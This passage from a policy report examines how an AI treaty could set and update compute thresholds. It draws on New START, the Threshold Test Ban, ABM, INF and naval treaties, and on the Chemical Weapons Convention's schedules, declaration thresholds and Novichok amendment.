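Drafters should start the estimate by writing down the assumption that makes the threshold useful. For a training ban, the assumption is that nobody can produce the feared capability with fewer FLOP than the ceiling. For a reporting threshold, it is that the runs above the threshold are few enough for the treaty body to examine. For an exemption for small clusters, it is that these clusters would take impractically long to complete a forbidden run. Drafters can then ask what would make the assumption false and how soon that could happen.

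For a training ban, the threshold stays useful for L = log(C0 / T) / log(g) years. Suppose the parties believe that the capability they fear takes 10^26 FLOP today, and they set the ceiling at 10^24. The hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years with a g of 3, 2.6 years with 6, two years with 10 and 13 months with 60. If inference or distillation cuts the training compute needed by a factor of ten, each of these periods halves.

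The starting value, C0, matters as much as the rate, g. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. If the true requirement is 10^25 rather than 10^26, the ceiling also loses half its expected life. A drafter should therefore record ranges for both C0 and g, and calculate the ceiling's life for the worst plausible combination.

The same formula, with the breaking point in place of T, estimates how long enforcement will work. In this example satellite detection is already inadequate, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations within a year. With measures that limit hidden clusters to 1,000 chips, enforcement would work for about 25 months if g is 3 and 15 months if g is 6. Both periods are much shorter than the ceiling's own useful life, so the enforcement period is the one to plan around.

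A reporting threshold needs the reverse calculation. Its life in years is log(T / C) / log(h), where T is the threshold, C is the training compute of an ordinary model and h is the yearly growth factor of that compute. At the historical h of 4.1, a threshold a hundred times above ordinary models would last a little over three years. Chip limits and benchmarks do not follow a smooth curve, so how long earlier ones lasted is a better guide than a formula. A product appeared below the 2022 transfer rate limit after about a month, and a drafter should expect a named benchmark to last one or two years at most.

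The drafter must subtract from each life the time it takes to notice a problem and change the number. If a full amendment took two years, parties who estimated g at 6 would have to begin the first one about seven months after the treaty entered into force. If g were 60, even an amendment begun on the day of entry into force would take effect more than ten months too late.

The treaty body could keep its estimate of g current by tracking new models. It should not let the result change the ceiling automatically, but an apparent acceleration would be reason enough to call a meeting of experts. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the trials that contained no acceleration.

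The choice among the estimates should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For a ban meant to prevent an irreversible disaster, a g of 10 or more is a sensible planning figure, even though the slower estimates may prove right. For a reporting duty, where mistakes do less harm, the middle of the range is adequate.

Drafters also need to estimate how long a unit of measurement will stay useful. If the treaty defines an H100-equivalent as a fixed number of operations per second, the unit can keep its meaning long after NVIDIA stops selling the chip. But the unit would lose its usefulness if new chips made that speed a poor guide to training capacity. American officials kept using MTOPS for more than five years after experts told government auditors that it was invalid.

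## Writing the limit into the treaty text: nuclear arms treaties

Negotiators of nuclear arms treaties have usually put the main numbers in the articles, because those numbers are most of what the two sides bargain over. If they left the numbers to a commission, they would be signing a treaty without its main terms. In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed that New START would limit each side to a number of long-range missiles and bombers between 500 and 1,100, and a number of warheads between 1,500 and 1,675. Their negotiators needed nine more months to agree on 700 and 1,550.

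Legislatures then voted on those figures. The US Senate held more than 20 hearings on New START and approved it by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). Both houses of the Russian parliament approved it in January 2011, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) provides that amendments enter into force by the same procedure as the treaty itself, so the senators knew that the 1,550-warhead limit could not change without another Senate vote.

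That assurance matters for planning, because nuclear forces take years to build or dismantle. New START gave each side seven years to get below the treaty's limits. The United States did so partly by disabling four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its missile submarines, which makes sense only if the other side will still be bound by its limit when the work is finished.

A limit written into the articles is hard to loosen quietly, but a party can still abandon it by withdrawing from the treaty. Although an amendment needed the consent of both governments and their legislatures, either government could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

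Critics also doubted that the limits changed much. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* reports their argument that Russia would probably have reduced its forces even without an agreement. Even if they were right, the limits had some value because they stopped Russia from rebuilding its forces while the treaty lasted.

### New START, layer by layer

New START has numbers at every level, and the political weight of a number generally falls as one moves outwards from the articles.

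| Layer | Main content | Examples of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Article II | Central limits | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
| Article III | Counting rules | One warhead for each deployed bomber |
| Article IV | Where weapons may be | At most 10 test bombers; at most 30 days in transit between facilities |
| Protocol | Definitions, data, notifications and inspection rules | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves its factory; flight data from up to five test launches a year |
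| Annexes to the Protocol | Details of inspections, notifications and flight data | Two neutron detectors in an American inspection kit |

The presidents had planned only the first two central limits. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the negotiators added the third to prevent "break-out", in which a country keeps spare launchers in storage and deploys them quickly after leaving the treaty. The limit of ten test bombers in Article IV closes a smaller gap, because inspectors had no right to examine those aircraft.

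Article II of New START applies its limits to weapons "as counted in accordance with Article III", so the counting rules have the same protection as the limits. New START counts each deployed bomber as one warhead. START I, the previous treaty, counted ten warheads for each of the first 150 American bombers that carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Under that rule, a country with 60 deployed bombers would have used up 600 of the 1,550 warheads it was allowed, instead of 60.

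START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, even if a particular missile carried fewer. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate but required inspectors to check individual missiles against the declared data.

The 90 definitions are in the Protocol, and several determine whether a weapon counts at all. For example, when a missile is taken out of its launcher for maintenance, both become "non-deployed", and the owner must report the change within five days. Neither then counts towards the limit of 700, although the launcher still counts towards the limit of 800.

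The treaty never defines "strategic offensive arms", the phrase in its title. It lists the existing types of missile and bomber in Article III and defines the general categories in the Protocol, so a new model of intercontinental missile counts automatically, but a new kind of weapon outside those categories does not. Either side could raise such a weapon in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which the treaty set up to discuss its operation, but the owner did not have to delay deployment during the talks.

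The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* considered these definitions too loose. It pointed out that the treaty does not mention missiles on trains, and argued that a country could put intercontinental missiles on aircraft and benefit from the generous counting rule for bombers. The Senate responded by recording its understanding that the limits would cover missiles on trains. Neither side deployed either system under the treaty, so these readings were never tested. Even when the articles firmly fix the number, a drafter should ask what a developer could build that falls just outside each definition.

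### What the Bilateral Consultative Commission could change

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission could change the Protocol and its annexes without an amendment if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations" under the treaty. The State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) describes this as established practice and gives examples from START I. That treaty's commission had agreed on ways to confirm the dimensions of submarine missiles, on notices of rescheduled activities and on diplomats meeting inspectors at airports. The New START commission could also negotiate an amendment, but it would have needed the Senate's consent.

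The texts of the first eight agreements show how the two governments used this power. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set procedures for demonstrating equipment that plays back missile flight data. Three later agreements relied on the power to change the Protocol:

- Agreement 6 (2015) set a deadline of 120 days into each year for discussing the exchange of flight data.
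- Agreement 7 (2017) revised the list of American radiation detectors in an annex and added rules for handling such equipment.
- Agreement 8 (2017) shifted the reporting dates for 2018, so that one set of data would end on 5 February, the day the central limits took effect.

The Commission could also agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". It used this power in Agreement 5 (2014) to create a new numerical threshold without needing a vote in any legislature. During inspections of Trident II submarine missiles, the Americans placed a cover over the warheads, and inspectors needed to know that it sat in the same position as in an earlier demonstration. The agreement required two measurements of the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor. Their average had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark, 23 centimetres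 for one type of cover and 24 for the other.

In practice, the eight agreements dealt with how each side checked the other's weapons. None changed what each side could own by altering a central limit, a counting rule or a definition. The definitions are in the Protocol, where the Commission could make changes. But a new definition of "deployed heavy bomber" that left out half of a country's bombers would have affected its obligations under Article II and so required an amendment. The "substantive rights" test therefore protected important numbers wherever they were in the documents.

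The line is less clear in verification. Agreement 7 also required a country to remove any detector that turned out to measure radiation other than neutrons. This requirement limits what an inspector can learn, so it arguably limits a substantive right. The two governments evidently disagreed, and the treaty does not define "substantive". They could manage without a definition because each had a veto in the Commission. If an AI treaty let a majority decide, an outvoted state would not have that safeguard.

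START I, in force from December 1994 to December 2009, had a similar structure but more numbers. Its articles set a limit of 6,000 warheads and several lower limits for particular weapons, such as 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles. Its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission used its power freely. According to a footnote in the commission's records, its first agreement added a whole annex to one of the protocols in October 1992, more than two years before the treaty entered into force.

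### The end of New START

New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The two governments agreed on the full five in February 2021, and under the treaty's terms this needed no new Senate vote. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop taking part in verification and in the Commission (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2023). Russia said it would still respect the central limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check.

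The suspension also closed the forum for disputes about counting. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* notes that under a working treaty, Russia could have pursued its complaints about how the United States converted weapons to remove them from the count, and the United States could have raised its questions about new kinds of Russian arms.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, reports that the United States showed no interest because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August, but Kommersant says the two countries have no tacit understandings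 either.

In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Their declaration contained no arms control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the problem of measurement

Article I of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty forbids underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1974 but did not bring it into force until December 1990. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons throughout, but the two governments disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was complying with it.

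The United States estimated Soviet yields from earthquake sensors in other countries. The basic relation is

m = a + b log10(Y),

where m is the seismic magnitude of the explosion, Y is its yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that analysts estimate from tests of known yield. The difficulty is that a depends on the rock. The hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic energy than the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test of the same yield looks larger from a distance. With b at about 0.75, an uncorrected difference of 0.35 in magnitude would make a 150-kiloton explosion look like one of about 440 kilotons.

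American analysts knew about this difference but argued for years over the size of the correction. Even with a good correction, a single estimate was commonly uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. From 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the seismic evidence and found the estimates consistent with Soviet compliance.

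The original protocol might have prevented much of this. It required each side to tell the other about the geology of its test sites and the yields of two past tests in each distinct area, which would have let analysts calibrate a. But the two sides were to exchange this data only at ratification, and American doubts about verification were one reason the treaty remained unratified. The data that could have settled those doubts was therefore unavailable.

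The two governments resolved this by measuring explosions together. In 1988 each allowed a team from the other country to measure a test at its own site. The American team put a cable in a hole close to the explosive and estimated the yield from how fast the spreading shock wave crushed it. A new protocol of June 1990 gave each side the right to take such measurements at any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. The Senate then approved the treaty by 98 votes to none. When the treaty entered into force, it had little left to limit, since the Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier.

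The negotiators had recognised from the start that designers cannot predict the yield of a new weapon exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A training run is easier to plan than a nuclear test, but a developer can still exceed its estimate when it has to repeat part of a run. An AI treaty should specify what happens in that case.

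A compute limit could run into the same dispute over measurement. Suppose inspectors know that a developer used 1,000 H100s for 30 days but not how efficiently they ran. At 20 percent of their rated speed, the chips would have performed about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is legal under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. At 60 percent, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10^24, which is a serious violation. The parties would do well to test their estimation method on runs of known size before the ceiling takes effect, and to exchange calibration data when they sign the treaty instead of waiting for ratification.

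### The missile defence agreements of 1997

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles but allowed defences against shorter-range ones. Article VI banned giving the permitted systems the ability to stop long-range missiles, or testing them for that ability, but it did not specify a speed or range at which the ban began. This omission caused little trouble until the 1990s, when the United States was developing faster interceptors to protect troops abroad.

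After several years of talks, the parties signed two agreed statements in September 1997 that supplied the missing numbers. An interceptor with a speed of up to 3 kilometres per second was legal as long as nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on targets applied to faster interceptors, but the statements left each country to judge whether its own were legal. The 3-kilometre-per-second threshold therefore left the harder cases open, and these were also the most likely to arise as technology improved.

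The 1997 agreements never took effect. According to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, Russia's lower house of parliament had made the entry into force of START II, a separate nuclear reductions treaty, depend on American ratification of the agreements. President Clinton did not submit them to the U.S. Senate, where opponents of the ABM Treaty were strong and a vote on a technical clarification would have become a vote on missile defence. President Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and because Russia's condition was never met, START II never entered into force either.

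An earlier change to the ABM Treaty went much better. The original text allowed each side two defended areas. In 1974 the two governments signed a protocol that reduced this to one, and it entered into force in 1976. The protocol went through the full ratification procedure, which worked because neither side wanted a second area.

### The INF Treaty and a disputed missile

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its articles also defined range. A ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance at which a country had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, which another country cannot determine from a test flight alone.

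In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, that broke the ban. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each set of tests could look legal on its own. The United States said the tests broke the treaty because both sets used the same ground-launched missile.

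Russia denied this. In January 2019 it displayed what it described as the missile's launch container and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States dismissed the static display, which could not show how much fuel the missile held. The treaty's inspections might have helped, but under its text they had ended in 2001, 13 years after it entered into force and long after the banned missiles were gone. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

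The two sides disagreed about a measurement and had no inspection to resolve it. Neither argued that 500 kilometres had become the wrong limit. American officials also disliked that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles in the banned range.

### Warship limits and the escalator clause

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed its limits in the articles as well. No battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. The treaty also capped each country's total battleship tonnage, at 525,000 tons for the United States and for Britain, and 315,000 for Japan. Article XXI required a conference after eight years to consider changes in view of "possible technical and scientific developments".

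The limits on smaller ships showed a weakness much sooner. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but the treaty set no overall limit on cruisers. The major navies soon treated the maximum as the standard design and competed to build ships of that size. Some ships exceeded it, including Italy's Zara-class cruisers, which were each more than 1,000 tons too heavy. The treaty provided no inspectors to check. In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted overall limits on cruisers too, but these did not address the cheating on the size of individual ships.

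Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. The United States, Britain and France signed another London treaty in March 1936, knowing that Japan might build without limits. They therefore wrote conditional changes into the text. The treaty lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches unless Japan and Italy agreed to the lower figure by April 1937. An "escalator clause" also let the parties exceed the treaty's limits, after notice and consultation, if a country outside the treaty exceeded them.

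Both provisions took effect. Japan refused the lower gun limit, so the limit went back to 16 inches, and the United States changed the design of its new battleships to carry the larger guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its ships and kept them. In 1938, after Japan would not say whether its new ships respected the limits, the three parties invoked the escalator clause and raised the maximum battleship size to 45,000 tons. Japan had already begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns.

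The clause kept the parties within a common limit for a little longer, and it meant they did not have to choose between obeying a one-sided rule and abandoning the treaty. But it did this by loosening the limit, which is tolerable when each navy mainly cares about its strength relative to others. It would be dangerous in a ban on training large models, because the limit would rise whenever an outsider trained one, and each additional large run would add to the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

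### Old numbers and broken politics

One way to separate these failures is to ask whether an easier procedure for changing the number would have prevented them.

| Limit | Main problem | Would an easier change have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| New START ceilings | Russia ended verification, and the parties agreed on no successor | No. They could have kept the same numbers if both had wanted to. |
| 150-kiloton test limit | Disputed estimates of yield | Not for the number. Earlier changes to the measuring rules would have. |
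| ABM Treaty's line between defences | No number, then American rejection of the treaty's central ban | Perhaps in the mid-1990s, but not by 2001. |
| INF range limits | Disputed range of one missile, with no inspections | No. |
| Washington cruiser limits | A maximum size without a total | Yes, for the missing total. |
| 1936 battleship limits | Japan stayed outside and built larger ships | The treaty had one, and it delayed the collapse. |

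Technology or ship design had clearly made the rules outdated only in the ABM and naval cases, and in both the final damage was political. This does not mean that numbers in treaty articles rarely go out of date, because the nuclear treaties limited things whose danger changes slowly. Missiles became more accurate over the decades, but a 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as in 1974.

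Training compute differs from the quantities that nuclear treaties limit, because rising algorithmic efficiency lets a run of the same size produce a more capable model each year. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence for fixing an AI treaty's ban, counting rules and consent requirements in its articles, but much weaker evidence for fixing the FLOP threshold there.

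## Putting lists and quantities in an annex: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons are a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, because chemists can invent new poisons and ordinary industry uses many of the materials a weapons programme would need. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, deals with this by keeping its ban in the articles and putting nearly all its lists and quantities in annexes. The parties can change much of the annexes without ratifying the treaty again.

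### A ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

Article II of the Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. It covers every toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine, research or industry, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. This general purpose criterion also covers chemicals first made after diplomats wrote it. A state that keeps 50 tonnes of a poison for research that needs a few grams breaks the rule, even though the article sets no numerical limit.

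Inspectors cannot check the purpose of chemical production at every plant in the world, so the annexes narrow their task. The Annex on Chemicals lists particular chemicals in three Schedules. The Verification Annex sets the quantities at which a state must declare them or admit inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague, receives the declarations and carries out the inspections.

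OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives criteria for each Schedule. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, have little or no permitted use and either were developed as weapons or closely resemble chemicals that were. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have served as weapons or could help to make them, but industry may produce them in bulk. According to the annex, the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" and serve only to identify chemicals for verification.

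An outdated list therefore weakens verification but does not legalise a weapon. If a government invents a nerve agent that fits no Schedule, it may be able to run a small plant without declaring it, and routine inspectors will not be looking for the agent. But the government still violates the Convention by making the agent as a weapon. A treaty that only bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP has no general ban to fall back on when that threshold becomes outdated.

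The lists have some effect beyond verification. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* explains that states may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. They may also make them only within fixed quantities, and they may not send Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the Convention. Adding a chemical to a schedule can therefore ban a previously lawful activity, which gives governments a reason to want a say in what is added.

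### What each quantity triggers

The strictest limits apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes, and the main production site is a "single small-scale facility" that the state has approved. Part VI of the Verification Annex, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), allows one further facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Other facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for those uses do not have to declare it.

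For the remaining categories, the Convention sets one threshold for declaring a plant site and usually a higher one for inspecting it. The Schedule 2 figures are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification Part VII*, and the declaration thresholds for unlisted chemicals are in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification Part IX*. The Schedule 3 declaration threshold is in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The inspection thresholds are in *Thresholds*, published by India's national authority (NACWC).

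| Chemicals | A state must declare a site above, per year | Inspectors may visit above, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective purposes | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2A: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A: amiton and PFIB, two highly toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B: mainly ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
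| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes |

The thresholds range from 100 grams to 200 tonnes, a factor of two million, because a few kilograms of a nerve agent matter more than a shipload of solvent. For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, so a plant that grows gradually starts reporting its activity before it becomes liable to inspection. The duty to declare also covers any site that passed the threshold in one of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next, so an owner can't avoid it by cutting production for a year.

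The last two rows of the table cover plants that handle no listed chemical, based on what those plants could make if converted. This gives inspectors some protection against gaps in the lists.

### Two ways to change the Convention

Article XV has a full amendment procedure and a simplified one (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XV Amendments*). For a full amendment, a party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who circulates it. If at least a third of the parties say within 30 days that they want to consider it, an Amendment Conference meets. The amendment passes only if a majority of all parties (at least 97 of 193) vote for it and none vote against.

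An amendment takes effect 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Each yes vote adds another ratification to wait for, so broad support can delay the amendment. Once in force, it binds all parties, including those that abstained or were absent, so a state that opposes an amendment has to attend and vote against it.

The simplified procedure has six steps:

1. A party sends the proposed text and supporting information to the Director-General, who passes them to all parties and to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states.
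2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the Convention.
3. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Executive Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject it.
4. The parties have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a seat, decides at its next session.
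6. The Director-General notifies the parties of an approved change, and it takes effect for all of them 180 days later unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

Step 4 is a form of tacit acceptance, a rule by which a change takes effect unless enough states object before a deadline. Here, a single objection stops automatic approval. The Conference must then treat the proposal as a matter of substance, which Article VIII allows it to decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. One state alone can therefore delay a change but cannot prevent it or opt out of it. If every step takes the full time allowed and nobody objects, a change takes 360 days.

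Article XV sends every change to the Annex on Chemicals through this procedure, but changes to the other annexes qualify only if they concern administrative or technical matters. A party would therefore have to show that a change was technical to raise the declaration threshold for Schedule 2B chemicals from 1 tonne to 5, but not to add a chemical to the list. The Convention does not define "technical", just as New START did not define "substantive". Instead, the Executive Council examines whether a change qualifies, and if a party objects, the Conference decides.

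Some parts of the annexes can change only by full amendment: two sections of the Confidentiality Annex, Part X of the Verification Annex (which governs challenge inspections), and the definitions that relate only to those inspections. In a challenge inspection, one state demands that inspectors examine a site in another state, which could expose military or commercial secrets. The negotiators gave these rules the same protection as the articles but left them in the annexes. A drafter can do the same with any number that belongs in an annex for convenience but is too important for the shorter procedure.

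### The Novichok case, 2018 to 2020

The Schedules stayed unchanged for more than two decades. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces how the parties first changed them. Kelle was a senior policy officer at the OPCW until December 2019. Novichok is the popular name for a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed, but the OPCW does not use it for the added chemicals in any of its documents on the change. The formal dates below come from two Conference decisions, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (OPCW, 2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (OPCW, 2019), and from later notices by OPCW staff.

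| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | A nerve agent poisons Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW reports that its laboratories have confirmed the British identification of the chemical, which is on no Schedule. |
| 30 June 2018 | A second exposure to the chemical, in nearby Amesbury, leads to a death. |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. |
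| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits a proposal of its own, with five groups of chemicals. |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General issues his evaluation of the joint proposal. |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociates itself but does not block the decision. |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes to reject the Russian proposal. |
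| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the approval of the joint proposal, and Burundi objects to the rejection of the Russian one. |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and a modified Russian proposal by consensus. |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all parties. |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect. |

Seven months passed between the attack and the first formal proposal, although governments had raised the idea much earlier. On 4 April Guatemala asked whether the incident might lead the parties to use Article XV, and two weeks later Russia itself recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision. Kelle observes that the governments calling for a change did not fully appreciate that one of them had to propose it. The OPCW's staff had no power to start the procedure.

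After that, the officials narrowly met their deadlines. The Director-General's evaluation took 59 of the 60 days allowed, and the Council made its recommendation on the ninetieth day. Russia objected 85 days later. Without an objection, the change could have taken effect in October 2019. Sending it to the Conference added about eight months, bringing the whole procedure to 600 days.

The two sides disagreed about how broad the list should be. The joint proposal defined each family by a common core with four attached groups, each with up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle estimates that about 300 billion molecules are theoretically possible under this definition, even without ring-shaped variants. He multiplies 880 options for each of two groups by 386,760 combinations of the other two. Russia's version of the same families covered seven molecules. Russia objected that the broad definition might include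 substances of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might not be enough.

A broad chemical family has the same advantage as a broad chip definition, because a small change to the product does not take it off the list. A broad family also covers harmless products, but that was a small drawback here because the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had found no commercial use for any of the families it reviewed.

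Russia proposed adding five groups of chemicals to Schedule 1 as a package. The Director-General found that one group, a set of 14 chemicals, did not meet the criteria for the schedule, so the Council rejected the whole package. Russia later dropped that group, and the Conference adopted the other four together with the joint proposal. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) merges the overlapping parts into four new entries.

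Russia's objection therefore delayed the change but gave the parties time to agree on a longer list that Russia accepted. The delay did little legal harm because Article II already banned these agents as weapons. A 600-day delay would do more harm to an AI ceiling. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 19 in that time.

The change also exposed a gap in the treaty text. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) acknowledges that the Convention has no explicit rule on what states must declare after the list changes. The Convention requires states to declare existing facilities within 30 days of its entry into force for them, a deadline that had passed some 20 years earlier for most parties. OPCW staff had to work out separate answers for four situations. A state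 that was already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared facility, and meant to continue in 2021, had until 2 October 2020 to declare the facility. Lowering a reporting threshold in an AI treaty will raise the same question about training runs already under way, which a sentence in the annex could settle in advance.

### Why the list stood still until 2018

Long before Salisbury, Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, had described these agents in a 2008 memoir, and the Scientific Advisory Board had considered the subject in 2011.

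Kelle's account supports a scientific explanation most strongly. The Board could not confirm the claims about the agents' origin or properties, and published chemical structures contradicted each other, so it had good reason not to recommend a change. But the open literature was hardly better in 2018, when the Board still found no verifiable data on toxicity, and three governments drafted a proposal within months. They had a confirmed sample from Salisbury to work from. Even so, the parties could have acted earlier as a precaution, because the criteria for Schedule 1 allow them to list a chemical that closely resembles one already there and probably has similar properties.

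Governments may have known more than they published. When the Director-General asked the parties for information in 2018, only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent copies of published papers and patents. Governments had a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a precise entry in a public list could help someone make the agent. Delegates often raised this concern in the 2018 and 2019 debates.

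Politics probably played a part as well, although the evidence is less direct. A government that proposed listing these agents before 2018 would have implied that Russia had hidden a weapons programme. Britain made that accusation after the attack, when it told the Executive Council that Russia had failed for many years to declare programmes dating from the 1970s. Without a victim or a sample, a government had little to gain from starting such a quarrel, especially when Article II already banned the agents. Because the ban does not depend on the list, an outdated list is tolerable, but governments are also under less pressure to update it.

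The lack of proof explains the Board's caution, but not why the matter depended on a government volunteering. Article XV sets deadlines for every step after a proposal but none for making one. An AI treaty could close that gap by requiring a technical body to review its lists on fixed dates and allowing that body to propose changes itself.

### A percentage that took twelve years

The negotiators left some numbers out of the annexes. Part VII of the Verification Annex generally exempts mixtures with a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 chemical from declaration. States must declare such a mixture only if the ease of recovering the chemical and its total weight pose a risk to the Convention's purpose. The Conference was to approve guidelines on which mixtures must be declared.

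The concentration limit matters because a company can dilute a chemical and recover it later. If mixtures of up to 30 percent were exempt, a plant could handle several tonnes of a Schedule 2A chemical at 29 percent without declaring it, even though the threshold for the pure chemical is at most 100 kilograms.

The Conference first dealt with the issue in July 1999, in OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999). The following May, OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) set the limit for the less dangerous chemicals, so that states do not have to declare mixtures with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical. The same decision asked the Scientific Advisory Board to study the more toxic Schedule 2A chemicals, so that the Conference could decide on them at its next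 session, the sixth. The Conference did not decide until its fourteenth session, in December 2009, more than 12 years after the Convention entered into force.

OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009) exempts a mixture from declaration if it contains 1 percent or less of a Schedule 2A chemical. A mixture with more than 1 and up to 10 percent is exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical itself stays below the inspection threshold. For example, a plant that processes 10 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 5 percent PFIB handles 500 kilograms of PFIB, which is below the one-tonne inspection threshold, so the mixture is exempt. At 30 tonnes a year, the plant handles 1.5 tonnes of PFIB and the state must declare it.

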